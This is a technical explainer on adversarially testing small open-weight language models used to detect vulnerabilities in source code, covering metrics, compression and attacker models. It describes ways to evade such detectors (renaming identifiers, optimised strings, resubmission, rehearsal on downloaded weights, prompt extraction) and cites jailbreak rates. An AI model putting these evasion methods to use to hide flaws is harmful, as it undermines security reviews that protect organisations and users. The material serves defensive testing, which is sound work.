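# Adversarial testing of small open-weight language models before they are used to find vulnerabilities in code

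## Small open-weight models as vulnerability detectors

Adversarial testing of a vulnerability detector means altering code to mislead it and counting the flaws it found before the alteration but now misses. The detectors covered here are language models small enough to run on an organisation's own hardware. Security teams use them to find exploitable mistakes in source code, such as a missing length check or a database query that contains unfiltered user input. A model that does this well on ordinary code may do badly when the code's author is trying to hide the flaw, and its score on ordinary code gives little indication of how much worse it will do.

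### The task

In the simplest version of the task, a detector takes source code and labels it vulnerable or benign. Many detectors also give a weakness type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of more than 900 kinds of software mistake that the non-profit MITRE maintains. Some also identify the file, function or line that contains the weakness. Here, "detector" means the model, its prompt and the program that reads its answer, because changing any of them can change the label.

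Take this C function, which stores a name that a caller hands to it:

```c
void set_name(const char *name) {
    char buf[16];
    strcpy(buf, name);
    save_record(buf);
}
```

`strcpy` copies characters until it reaches the zero byte that ends every C string, and it copies that byte too, so `buf` has room for 15 characters. If a caller passes 16 or more, the copy runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites whatever the program keeps next to it. That can crash the program or, in bad cases, give control of it to whoever supplied the string. The patched twin has one more line:

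```c
void set_name(const char *name) {
    char buf[16];
    if (strlen(name) >= sizeof(buf)) return;
    strcpy(buf, name);
    save_record(buf);
}
```

The two snippets are nearly identical as text. A detector that reacts to the word `strcpy` flags both, while one that treats any `strlen` as proof of safety labels both correctly, but for a bad reason. It would miss the overflow if the check used `>` instead of `>=`.

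The full answer for the first function is "vulnerable, CWE-121 (stack-based buffer overflow), third line". CWE-121 sits under CWE-787 (out-of-bounds write), which sits under the broader CWE-119, so a detector that answers CWE-119 is right but not very helpful. Researchers differ on how much credit to give such an answer. In *Adaptive Hierarchical Evaluation of LLMs and SAST tools for CWE Prediction*, Adnan and Kuhn (2026) multiply the number of steps between the answer and the true type by a penalty. Among ordinary CWE answers, those that are too general get the heaviest penalty (2.0). In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) accept only a direct parent or child of the true type when they score by CWE, so CWE-119 would count as wrong here.

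The label also depends on code outside the function. If every caller trims the name to 15 characters first, nothing can overflow. The example assumes that some caller passes on a string from the network unchecked. Li and colleagues point out that a model given only the function may raise a false alarm because a check is elsewhere in the code, or miss a flaw because the code that triggers it is elsewhere. One solution is to let the model search the whole repository. *Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of Cisco models that work this way. The model receives a CWE description and read-only access to a terminal, issues up to 15 commands, and submits a ranked list of files. This task is more about locating a flaw than deciding whether one exists, and scores on the two tasks are not comparable.

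### Which models, and why run them locally

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whether or not its developer also publishes the training data. "Small" means roughly 1 to 15 billion parameters, which fits on one ordinary graphics processor (GPU). At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 14 GB of memory for its parameters alone. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is just above that range, but it is a useful reference point because it uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and appears in most of the comparisons. A team can give a general-purpose model written instructions (a prompted model) or train it further on examples of vulnerabilities (a fine-tuned model).

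The most common reason for running such a model locally is confidentiality. Vijay and colleagues note that company security policies often forbid sending source code to an outside service. AISLE's *Your Security Shouldn't Depend on Someone Else's API* makes the same case for regulated industries, though AISLE sells AI security tools. Confidentiality still depends on the set-up. Antares' command-line tool, for example, sends file paths and selected source code to whichever model server the user has configured, and its local logs may keep excerpts of the code.

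Cost is another reason to use a small model. Vijay and colleagues estimate that a run of 500 repository searches with their 3-billion-parameter model costs less than a dollar in rented GPU time, against $141 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Those are the vendor's figures, and they leave out the work of maintaining the machine and reading the false alarms. Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* that GPU memory also limits how much code a self-hosted model can take in at once, while paid subscriptions offered up to a million tokens (word fragments).

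Some networks have no outside connection, so the team can only use a local model and has to carry in every update by hand. A downloaded model also stays the same until the team replaces it, whereas a provider can alter or withdraw a hosted one. A test result from March therefore still applies in October if the team hasn't replaced the model. However, nobody else repairs the model's weaknesses, and an attacker can download the same file and practise on it.

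A model with fixed parameters can still give different answers about the same code. Adnan and Kuhn ran each of seven open-weight models, with 6.7 to 32 billion parameters, three times on the same Python functions, at a setting that leaves some randomness in the output. All three runs named the same CWE for 82% of functions in the most consistent combination of model and test set, and for 8% in the least consistent.

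### Precision, recall and F1

A detector's label can be right or wrong in two ways each. An alarm on vulnerable code is a true positive (TP), and an alarm on benign code is a false positive (FP). A "benign" label on benign code is a true negative (TN), and on vulnerable code it is a false negative (FN), a missed flaw. Three scores follow:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

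Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, recall is the share of vulnerabilities found, and F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low.

F1 ignores true negatives, so it should be reported with the false-positive rate. Suppose a test set holds 100 vulnerable functions and their 100 patched versions. A detector that flags 60 of the vulnerable functions and 30 of the patched ones has a precision of 0.67 (60/90), a recall of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.63 (120/190). A detector that flags every function has a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1.00 and a higher F1 of 0.67, even though it doesn't distinguish vulnerable code from patched code. The false-positive rate is 30% for the first detector and 100% for the second.

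Balanced test sets also overstate precision. In a codebase where 100 of 10,000 functions are vulnerable, the first detector would find 60 of them and raise 2,970 false alarms, so about one alarm in fifty would be real.

Evaluations also need to define a true positive. Li and colleagues examined 400 answers about vulnerable code from Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba. The model classified the code as vulnerable in 138 answers, but only about 15 of those described the real flaw. In 122 of the 138, the CWE was wrong, though a few of these answers still described the right mistake. The other 16 gave an acceptable CWE, but 9 of them had explanations unrelated to the real flaw. The main results therefore count an alarm as true only if a second, larger model judges that the explanation matches the known flaw.

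### What small models could do by late 2026

In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning from two larger models, after discarding reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. They report that, on their own test set in Python, C/C++ and Java, it outscored OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, commercial models from early 2025 that have since been superseded. They also report that a version with search tools found 15 previously unknown flaws in five popular projects.

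Li and colleagues then retested it alongside their own detector, OpenVul, which is built on Qwen3-4B. The test used 1,970 C and C++ samples, half vulnerable and half the patched versions of the same code. All scores in the table are percentages.

| Detector | Parameters | F1 | Both twins right | Flaw reported in neither twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnLLM-R | 7B | 12.18 | 5.08 | 89.61 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 4B | 15.20 | 7.45 | 87.61 |
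| gpt-oss-20b, prompted | 20B | 26.18 | 12.98 | 81.62 |
| OpenVul | 4B | 38.25 | 21.08 | 68.91 |

VulnLLM-R scores below a general-purpose model about half its size. Some of that gap must come from the stricter scoring and the different code, and Li and colleagues were testing a rival to their own model. Still, a detector's score on its makers' test set is evidently a poor guide to its score on other test sets.

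OpenVul is the best small detector in this comparison. On pairs of vulnerable and patched code, it finds the flaw in only about 26% of the vulnerable samples, even when no one is trying to deceive it. About 72% of its alarms are correct, but that figure is an upper bound because Li and colleagues do not count an alarm on patched code as false if it concerns a flaw other than the repaired one.

Fine-tuning produced that improvement over Qwen3-4B, but it does not always help. Two earlier training recipes made the same base model score lower than it did without fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also found that rewarding the model during training for naming the right CWE made it drift towards calling nearly everything safe, because "safe" is much easier to get right. Nie and colleagues saw the same drift with a similar reward.

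On the file-finding task, Vijay and colleagues report an average file-level F1 of 0.223 for the 3-billion-parameter Antares model, 0.209 for the 1-billion version and 0.135 for the 350-million version. GPT-5.5 scored 0.221 at its default setting, gpt-oss-20b 0.070, and the rule-based scanner Semgrep 0.086. Cisco developed the Antares models and ran these tests itself. It released the two smaller models but kept the 3-billion one for internal use, so outside teams can check only some of the Antares results. Scores also varied widely across tasks. The 3-billion model reached 0.828 on repositories under 100 KB but fell below 0.04 on the most complex quarter of the tasks. Every scored task contained a flaw. The benchmark has a second phase with patched code, where the right answer is "nothing found", but Vijay and colleagues did not run it, so these results do not provide a false-alarm rate.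 In its announcement of the models, Cisco says that expert review remains necessary.

A more modest use of a small model is to rank code for review. In *Look Here, Then Decide*, De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used Intern-Decision-4B, which returns a score for each permitted answer and writes no text. They measured its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable function scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. The AUC was 0.73 when vulnerable functions were compared with unrelated benign ones, but only 0.56 when they were compared with their own patched versions. The model would therefore barely distinguish the two versions of `set_name`.

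The researchers therefore put the small model inside a larger program. Fixed rules picked out suspicious functions in more than 4,000 open-source projects, the small model ranked them, and stronger coding agents and human reviewers checked the top-ranked ones. The campaign confirmed 187 memory-safety flaws, but it is hard to say how much the small model contributed. On 75 published vulnerabilities from projects outside the campaign's findings, its ranking put the relevant function in the top 25 for its repository 21% of the time. This was 1.4 times as often as a random ordering of the same lists, a small but real gain. There is less doubt about the model's speed, which was 9.8 decisions a second on a consumer gaming card.

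The most publicised claims for small models come from AISLE. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access, along with several serious flaws it had found. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave the code containing those flaws to much smaller models and concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model. Fort founded AISLE, and Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) describes its product as such a system, combining proprietary and fine-tuned open models. Fort acknowledged that his tests gave the models the vulnerable function directly, often with a hint about what to consider, so they skipped the search through the codebase, which is most of the work of finding a vulnerability.

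According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, all eight models in a test by Fort, including gpt-oss-20b, found a memory flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Fort also tried a safe snippet in which user input appears to flow into a database query, but the program discards it a few lines later. gpt-oss-20b correctly identified the snippet as safe, while several larger commercial models did not. But when Fort showed the models the repaired FreeBSD code, gpt-oss-20b called it vulnerable in every run and invented reasons. This makes its success on the original code much weaker evidence of ability, since a detector that labels all code vulnerable would have succeeded too.

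Very large open-weight models have the same licence terms as small ones but need more powerful hardware. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored an F1 of 39.64 in Li and colleagues' comparison, just above OpenVul. Neef and colleagues tested models on four WordPress plugins, each with one known flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 found the flaw in 63% of attempts, MiniMax M2.5 in 48%, and the 122-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 in 35%, on a machine with four workstation GPUs. A team with one GPU can't infer much about its own detector from these results.

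### Adversarial examples and jailbreaks

An adversarial example is an input altered to make the model's answer wrong without changing the right answer. A detector $f$ is right about a piece of code $x$ with true label $y$ when $f(x)=y$. In that case, an altered version $x'$ is an adversarial example if its true label is still $y$ but $f(x')\neq y$.

For instance, a tester renames `buf` in the first version of `set_name`, or moves the copy into a helper function. Neither edit should change the program's behavior, so a long name should still overflow the buffer. If it does, and the detector flagged the original but labels the edited version "benign", the tester has an adversarial example. If the edit removed the overflow by mistake, "benign" is the correct label. An edit that makes the detector flag the patched version also fits the definition, and such false alarms waste reviewers' time.

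A jailbreak test measures whether a user can talk a model into producing content that its developer meant it to withhold. Cisco's AI Defense researchers ran such a test on eight open-weight models, using conversations that steered each model step by step towards disallowed output. The attacks' success rates ranged from 25.86% against Google's Gemma-3-1B-IT to 92.78% against Mistral Large-2. These rates don't measure how often the models miss flaws in code. If a model wrongly calls a buffer overflow "benign", its answer is still harmless text that no content filter will block.

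gpt-oss-20b shows how separate the two are. Cisco's researchers found it comparatively hard to jailbreak, yet it is the model that raised a false alarm on the repaired FreeBSD code in every run. The tests even disagree about refusals. A model that declines to answer has passed a jailbreak test, but a detector that declines to analyse `set_name` because the code looks dangerous has left the overflow unreported.

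## The configuration under test and the assumed attacker

A test result applies only to the configuration tested, so a team has to choose the detector's configuration before testing. The model's name alone does not specify the configuration precisely enough to repeat the test. Two teams using Llama 3.1 8B may have different files, one at the original precision and one compressed to about a quarter of the size, and they will probably have written different prompts. A team also has to decide what sort of attacker to imitate, because that determines which edits belong in the test.

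### Fixing the configuration

The record starts with the model file's release name, where the team downloaded it, and its cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes). It should also include the details that Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) give in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* for their tests of six detectors on 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions. These are the exact model releases, the prompt templates, the precision at which they loaded the open-weight models (16 bits, uncompressed), the longest code they allowed (4,096 tokens) and the rules for reading the answers.

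The length limit matters because many attacks add text. Sun and colleagues left out longer functions so that the edited versions would still fit. But a deployed detector has to cut long files off, split them or report an error, and the test should handle them the same way.

Sampling settings should also be held constant, especially temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. Sun and colleagues found that temperature changed the success rate of their attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o by only 1.8 percentage points. But randomness also means an attacker may get past the detector by resubmitting the same code. If a detector flags a particular flaw in 80% of runs, and each submission starts a new run, the chance that at least one of five submissions passes is $1-0.8^5$, or about 67%. A temperature of zero removes most of this variation. A team that keeps the randomness should include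 repeated submission among its attacks.

Finally, the team needs a rule for answers that its program can't read, because small models don't always follow the requested format. In *Guessing As A Service*, Panebianco, Isgrò and colleagues planned to test StarCoder2 7B for use in small companies, but dropped it because they couldn't get reliably structured answers. Sun and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the detector returns a valid answer with the label "benign", so refusals and garbled answers count as resistance. Over 99.9% of the answers in their tests were valid, so the rule made little difference to their results.

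How unreadable answers are scored could make a large difference elsewhere. Suppose a detector finds 100 flaws in the clean run, and after an attack it flags 60 of them, calls 30 benign and gives unreadable answers for the other 10. The attack has hidden 30 flaws if the deployed program blocks code whenever it can't read the answer, and 40 if it lets that code through. The scoring rule should match what the deployed program does.

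### Compressed models

Many teams compress a model so that it fits on cheaper hardware. The usual method is quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. In its simplest form, a program takes a block of parameters and rounds each one to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values:

$$\hat w = s\cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right),\qquad s=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{b-1}-1}$$

Here $w$ is the original parameter, $\hat w$ is its rounded value, $b$ is the number of bits and $s$ is the gap between neighbouring values. If the largest parameter in the block is 0.5, eight bits give a gap of about 0.004, and a parameter of 0.100 becomes 0.098. With four bits the gap is about 0.071, and the same parameter becomes 0.071. Four-bit rounding is less accurate, but it shrinks the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 GB to about 3.5 GB.

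Two other methods are pruning and distillation. Pruning removes the least important parameters, often by setting the ones closest to zero to exactly zero. Distillation trains a new, smaller model (the student) to reproduce the output scores of the original (the teacher).

Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025), in *Model Compression vs. Adversarial Robustness*, measured how pruning, quantisation and distillation affect resistance to attack. They fine-tuned three code models, CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART, on 13,041 examples from the OWASP Benchmark, a Java test suite for vulnerability scanners. They then compressed the models and kept pruned and quantised versions that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy. This limit allowed them to set up to 40% of CodeBERT's weights to zero. They distilled only CodeBERT, because the distillation tool does not support the other two designs. The distilled model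 took up 22 MB, the quantised one 232 MB and the original 476 MB.

The researchers ran four attacks that only rename identifiers, such as variables. Each attack tries new names, checks the detector's output and searches for a combination that changes the label. The attacks differ in how they search. For example, ALERT proposes names that suit the surrounding code, while WIR-Random starts with the names that influence the prediction most and replaces them at random.

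All four versions of CodeBERT labelled about 98% of the unaltered test code correctly. The table gives the percentage of those correct labels that each attack overturned. This percentage includes both false alarms on benign code and flaws that the attack hid.

| Attack on CodeBERT | Uncompressed | Pruned | Quantised | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT | 7.6 | 17.7 | 37.4 | 56.9 |
| BeamAttack | 7.0 | 15.8 | 44.1 | 55.0 |
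| MHM | 47.6 or 67.6 | 48.7 | 50.1 | 83.8 |
| WIR-Random | 40.9 or 50.9 | 58.2 | 44.1 | 72.2 |

The study's charts give two different baselines for MHM and WIR-Random, so it is hard to tell whether quantisation made the model less robust to those two attacks. The distilled model did worst under every attack, whichever baseline is right. Awal and colleagues suggest that distillation may make the boundary between the two labels less precise. The student is also trained to match the teacher's outputs only on the training code, and nothing in that process makes their outputs match on renamed code. However, the distilled model was about a tenth of the size of the quantised one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of distillation from the effect of size.

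Quantisation affected the three models very differently. ALERT's success rate rose from 7.6% to 37.4% on CodeBERT but changed little on CodeGPT (7.6% to 7.3%) and PLBART (10.9% to 12.3%). A result for one quantised model is therefore weak evidence about another.

All three models date from 2020 or 2021. CodeBERT has 125 million parameters, and as a detector it outputs a label without written reasoning. Results on newer models partly conflict with these findings. In *Smaller = Weaker?*, Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested quantised models from the LLaMA, DeepSeek, CodeGen and StarCoder families, with up to 33 billion parameters. They asked the models to write code, then reworded the requests by capitalising letters, substituting synonyms, or translating the text into German and back. The quantised version was more robust in 51.59% of the experiments and the original in 42.86%. These shares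 are close, and they don't show how large the differences in robustness were. Results from writing code may also be a poor guide to how well models find flaws in it.

The two studies disagree about the direction of the effect, but in both, a compressed model could match the original on clean inputs and still respond differently under attack. In one of Fang and colleagues' examples, a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and its quantised version both solved a small Python task, but only the quantised version still solved it after the translation changed "given" to "specified".

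Neither study attacked a compressed open-weight detector, the kind that teams now deploy. Sun and colleagues attacked detectors but ran the open-weight ones uncompressed. Panebianco and colleagues tested 4-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and CodeQwen1.5 7B, but only on ordinary code. Even without an attack, precision was poor, at 0.46 for Mistral and 0.38 for CodeQwen, on a test set where 21% of the samples were vulnerable.

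*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is more pessimistic about quantisation. It reports that quantised models inherit the weaknesses of the originals and add new ones, though researchers have studied generative models less thoroughly. It also cites research in which a model looked benign at full precision but became harmful after ordinary quantisation. A team that deploys a 4-bit model should therefore attack the 4-bit file itself, whatever the 16-bit version scored.

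### Who the attacker is and what they want

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues describes attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. Here the attacker can change the code that the detector reads, but not the detector itself. The attacker might be an outside contributor who proposes a change, an employee or contractor with access to the repository, or someone who writes a library that the organisation downloads. Tampering with the training data or the model file is poisoning under the NIST taxonomy, and editing test code is not a good way to look for it.

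The attacker usually aims to hide a flaw, which the taxonomy classes as an integrity violation because the detector's wrong answer benefits the attacker. Sun and colleagues assume an attacker who starts with vulnerable code that the detector flags and edits it until it passes. They leave open whether it would be easier to write a different flaw that the detector already misses. With today's small models, it often would be. In Li and colleagues' test, even OpenVul missed about three-quarters of the flaws in unaltered code, so an attacker who doesn't mind which flaw gets through may not need to disguise anything. Resistance to edits matters more as detectors find more of the flaws in unaltered code.

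Another aim is to raise so many false alarms that reviewers miss the real one or switch the detector off. Each false alarm is an integrity violation too, but together they resemble what the taxonomy calls an availability attack, because they keep people from using a service when they need it. The attacker may not need disguise for this either, since some models flag many ordinary benign functions. Sun and colleagues measured false-positive rates on such functions that ranged from 11% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to 70% for CodeAstra, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model.

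Sun and colleagues also applied their edits to 500 benign functions, and none of the functions that had passed in the clean run was then flagged as vulnerable. But they had designed those edits to push answers towards "benign". To measure how easily an attacker could cause false alarms, a tester has to design edits that push answers towards "vulnerable".

Whatever the attacker's aim, the program must still work after the edit, or nobody will merge or install it. If the attacker is hiding a flaw, the flaw must also remain exploitable. Further limits depend on what other checks the code goes through. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their optimised strings often look unnatural, especially as variable names, and that a style checker might catch them. A test of a fully automatic gate can allow such names if no style checker runs alongside it. If people also review the code, the team should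 report results with and without these names.

### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and full knowledge of the system, so they can calculate which changes to the text would move the answer furthest towards "benign", while other attackers have to guess. Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to analyse such an attacker is to test a system against the worst case.

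A query-only (black-box) attacker submits code and sees the detector's output. If the output includes a confidence score, the attacker can tell whether an edit helped even when the label stays the same. If the output is only "pass" or "fail", finding an edit that works is harder. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the edit on another model, without querying the target, and hopes it also works on the target.

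Many real attackers fall between these cases, in what the taxonomy calls the grey-box setting. They might know which public model a detector uses but not its prompt.

### Rehearsing on an identical copy

Open weights let an attacker run a query-only attack on a downloaded copy of the model, where there is no rate limit and the defender has no log of the attempts. On the compressed versions of CodeBERT, the four renaming attacks averaged between 91 and 799 queries each. At a merge gate, that would mean submitting the same function with new names up to several hundred times, and somebody would probably notice. On a downloaded copy, 799 queries would take less than a minute and a half at the speed De Wachter and colleagues measured for their small model. A detector that writes out its reasoning is slower, but the attacker can leave it running overnight. The attacker then sends the gate one ordinary-looking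 submission, which passes.

Rehearsal also makes weak attacks useful. If each new set of names had an independent 5% chance of hiding a flaw, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed with probability $1-0.95^{50}$, or 92%. Real attempts aren't independent, because in some functions almost no renaming would hide the flaw, so the true figure will be lower. Even so, a low success rate for a single attempt is weak evidence that an attacker who can keep trying in private will fail.

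The defender has the same freedom and can run a white-box attack on the exact file it will deploy, without query fees or a provider's permission, and repeat the attack after every change. Sun and colleagues could optimise attacks directly on three of their open-weight models, but could only try transfer attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini. Optimising one type of edit for a 32-billion-parameter model took about 20 hours on a data-centre GPU, although the resulting string could then be reused on any number of functions. The attacker still has the easier job, because hiding one flaw may be enough, while the defender must look for weaknesses across every kind of code the organisation uses.

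### How much a private fine-tune or prompt helps

A detector might be harder to attack if the team has fine-tuned the public model on its own code or written a prompt that outsiders have never seen. In tests by Sun and colleagues, a renaming attack prepared on a Qwen model hid 4.72% of the flaws that CodeAstra had found, compared with 85.41% when the attack was prepared on CodeAstra itself. But CodeAstra is a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, and an attacker who knew that would start with Mistral 7B. Sun and colleagues prepared their transfer attacks only on Qwen models, so their result doesn't show how much protection the fine-tuning gave.

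To measure that protection, the team should prepare one attack on the public base model with a generic prompt and another directly on the private detector, then run both unchanged on the private detector and compare their success rates. Suppose the detector finds 200 flaws in the clean run, and the attack prepared on the detector hides 150 of them. If the attack prepared on the base model hides 60, secrecy has reduced the success rate from 75% to 30%. If it hides 140, secrecy has reduced the rate only to 70%.

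The team also has to test how well the detector stays secret. An outsider who can submit code may learn about the detector from its answers, so the test should include a query attack limited to the feedback and number of submissions that outsiders would get. Vassilev and colleagues describe prompt extraction, in which an attacker induces a model to reveal its hidden instructions, and attacks that train a substitute model on the target's answers. Insiders may not need either method. If developers have the private detector in their editors and the merge gate uses the same one, any of them can practice evading it without submitting code to the gate. The 75% figure is the relevant one for those attackers.

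### Matching the attacks to the deployment

The same detector can face different attackers depending on how an organisation uses it. When it advises a developer, the developer is usually honest, and the danger comes from code they copied from elsewhere. When it gates merges automatically, it gives the attacker feedback, and there may be no human reviewer. When it scans packages, the attacker is a package author who may never learn whether a particular organisation's detector flagged the package, but who controls all of the package's files and can spend months preparing them.

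| Deployment | Assumed attacker and access | Attacks to run | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to a developer | Author of code that the developer copies; sees none of the detector's answers | Fixed rewrites, misleading comments, attacks prepared on the public base model, and edits designed to raise false alarms | A hidden flaw, or enough false alarms that developers stop reading the advice |
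| Automatic merge gate | Contributor or insider; sees "pass" or "fail", can resubmit, and can rehearse on a copy | White-box search on the deployed build, pass-or-fail queries up to the submission limit, and repeated submission of unchanged code | A flaw that passes on any permitted submission, including through an unreadable answer |
| Vetting of dependencies | Package author; controls every file, has plenty of time to rehearse, and rarely sees the result | Attacks prepared on the public base model and on the deployed build, misleading comments, very long files, and large amounts of benign code that looks suspicious | A hidden flaw anywhere in the package, or a real alarm lost among false ones |

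## Measuring the loss: F1, recall and attack success

After running its attacks, a team has two sets of labels for the same functions, one from the original code and one from the edited code. Some ways of describing the difference make a serious loss look small or a useless detector look robust.

### A worked example

Suppose the test set holds 100 vulnerable functions and 100 benign ones. In the clean run, the detector flags 70 of the vulnerable functions and 20 of the benign ones. It has missed 30 flaws, so its F1 is

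$$F_1=\frac{2\times 70}{2\times 70+20+30}=\frac{140}{190}=0.737$$

The team then edits the vulnerable functions without changing what they do, and the detector labels 28 of the 70 "benign". Assume that it still misses the other 30. It now finds 42 flaws and misses 58. Nobody edited the benign functions, so it still raises 20 false alarms:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times 42}{2\times 42+20+58}=\frac{84}{162}=0.519$$

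F1 has fallen by 0.218, or 30% of its original value, and recall by 28 percentage points, or 40% of its original value. All four figures describe the same 28 flaws, so a team has to say which one it is quoting.

Relative drops are easy to misread when the starting success rate is low. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) tested agents built on large commercial models on rewritten code. Their mean success rate fell from 32.8% to 20.4%, and the mean relative drop was 36.2%. The worst relative drop was 100%, but that agent had started at only 16.7%, so it lost 16.7 points. A hypothetical agent that fell from 60% to 20% would lose 40 points, more than twice as many, but its relative drop would be only 67%.

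Sun and colleagues measure each attack by its conditional attack success rate:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\mathrm{cond}}(A)=\frac{|\mathrm{Flip}(A)|}{|TP_{\mathrm{clean}}|}=\frac{28}{70}=40\%$$

$TP_{\mathrm{clean}}$ is the set of flaws found in the clean run, and $\mathrm{Flip}(A)$ is the subset that attack $A$ hides. The denominator leaves out the 30 flaws that the detector missed in the clean run, because an attacker has no need to hide them. Dividing by all 100 flaws would give 28%, and would make a detector look more robust the more flaws it missed in the clean run.

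Now suppose a second attack also hides 28 of the 70, and 10 of those are flaws that the first attack hid too. Together the attacks hide 28 + 28 − 10 = 46 flaws, which leaves 24 that the detector finds under both. Complete resistance is

$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{\left|\bigcap_k \mathrm{Resist}(A_k)\right|}{|TP_{\mathrm{clean}}|}=\frac{24}{70}=34\%$$

where $\mathrm{Resist}(A_k)$ is the set of flaws still found under attack $A_k$. The two success rates aren't enough to calculate this. If both attacks had hidden the same 28 flaws, complete resistance would be 60%, and with no overlap it would be 20%. The team therefore has to keep the result for each function. A further attack can lower complete resistance but never raise it, so the figure is only comparable between detectors that faced the same attacks.

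Sun and colleagues also report the drop in recall over all the vulnerable functions:

$$\Delta\mathrm{TPR}=\frac{|\mathrm{Flip}_{\cup}|}{N}=\frac{46}{100}=46\text{ points}$$

$\mathrm{Flip}_{\cup}$ is the set of flaws that at least one attack hides. $N$ counts only vulnerable functions, so it is 100 here, not 200. The drop equals clean recall multiplied by $(1-\mathrm{CR})$, so a detector with 5% recall can't lose more than 5 points, even if every attack succeeds. A small drop can therefore be the result of low clean recall.

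An attacker who can rehearse will use whichever edit works on each function. The last column of the table shows the result.

| | Clean run | First attack | Better attack for each function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found, of 100 | 70 | 42 | 24 |
| False alarms, of 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Precision | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| F1 | 0.737 | 0.519 | 0.333 |
| Found flaws hidden | – | 40% | 66% |

### How F1 rewards constant alarms

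A detector that labels everything "vulnerable" keeps its F1 of 0.667 on this test set under every attack, because no edit changes its output. It also has the best possible conditional attack success rate (0%) and complete resistance (100%). The working detector's F1, by contrast, falls to 0.519 under the first attack.

This problem extends beyond the set of 200 functions. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that a classifier that gives every example the same score gets its highest expected F1 by labelling them all positive. A team that tunes a weak detector for F1 may therefore push it towards flagging everything. *AEGIS* (2026) reports the false-positive rate beside F1 for this reason. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) prefers accuracy as the main score on balanced sets. In the worked example, accuracy falls from 75% to 61% under the first attack, while the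 constant alarm scores 50%.

A test set without benign code can't expose a detector that flags everything, because that detector gets a perfect F1 on it. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) used only vulnerable functions and notes that precision was 1.0 "by construction".

The clean figures from Sun and colleagues show the same problem in real detectors. The last two columns are calculated from the two before them, assuming for F1 that the two kinds of function are equally common.

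| Detector | Vulnerable code flagged (%) | Benign code flagged (%) | Difference (points) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-15B | 99.0 | not reported | – | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6 | 54.4 | 19.2 | 0.65 |
| CodeAstra | 69.1 | 70.0 | −0.9 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 46.0 | 36.2 | 9.8 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0 | 16.8 | 14.2 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.4 | 11.0 | 11.4 | 0.34 |

CodeAstra has the second-highest F1, but it flags benign functions about as often as vulnerable ones, so its alarms are almost no evidence of a flaw. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B has the lowest F1 but does distinguish the two slightly. StarCoder2-15B's 99% recall could come from an excellent detector or from one that flags nearly everything, and readers can't tell which without a false-positive rate. It also had the highest complete resistance of the four open-weight models, but a model that flags nearly everything would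 score high on that measure too.

Recall minus the false-positive rate, known as Youden's index, is a better first check than F1. It is zero for any detector whose labels don't depend on the code, and it doesn't change with the share of vulnerable functions in the test set.

The opposite failure is a detector that rarely raises an alarm. *SecLens* (Halder, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 large models on 203 vulnerable samples and their patched versions. On access-control flaws, GPT-5.4 had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.10. *SecLens* also weighted its measurements for different jobs. GPT-5.4 got an A for a head of engineering, who wants few false alarms, and a D for a chief security officer, who wants few missed flaws. F1 fixes the balance between the two errors in advance, so a single F1 score can't reflect both priorities.

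### Several different scores called F1

All the F1 scores above are for the "vulnerable" label. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for "vulnerable" and "benign". Weighted F1 averages the same two scores but weights each by the number of functions that truly have that label. On the balanced set, the constant alarm has an F1 of 0.667 for "vulnerable" and zero for "benign", so both averages are 0.333.

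Either average would expose the constant alarm, but both understate the effect of a hiding attack. The first attack in the worked example lowers plain F1 by 0.218 but macro F1 by only 0.154 (from 0.749 to 0.595), because the detector still classifies the benign functions as accurately as before.

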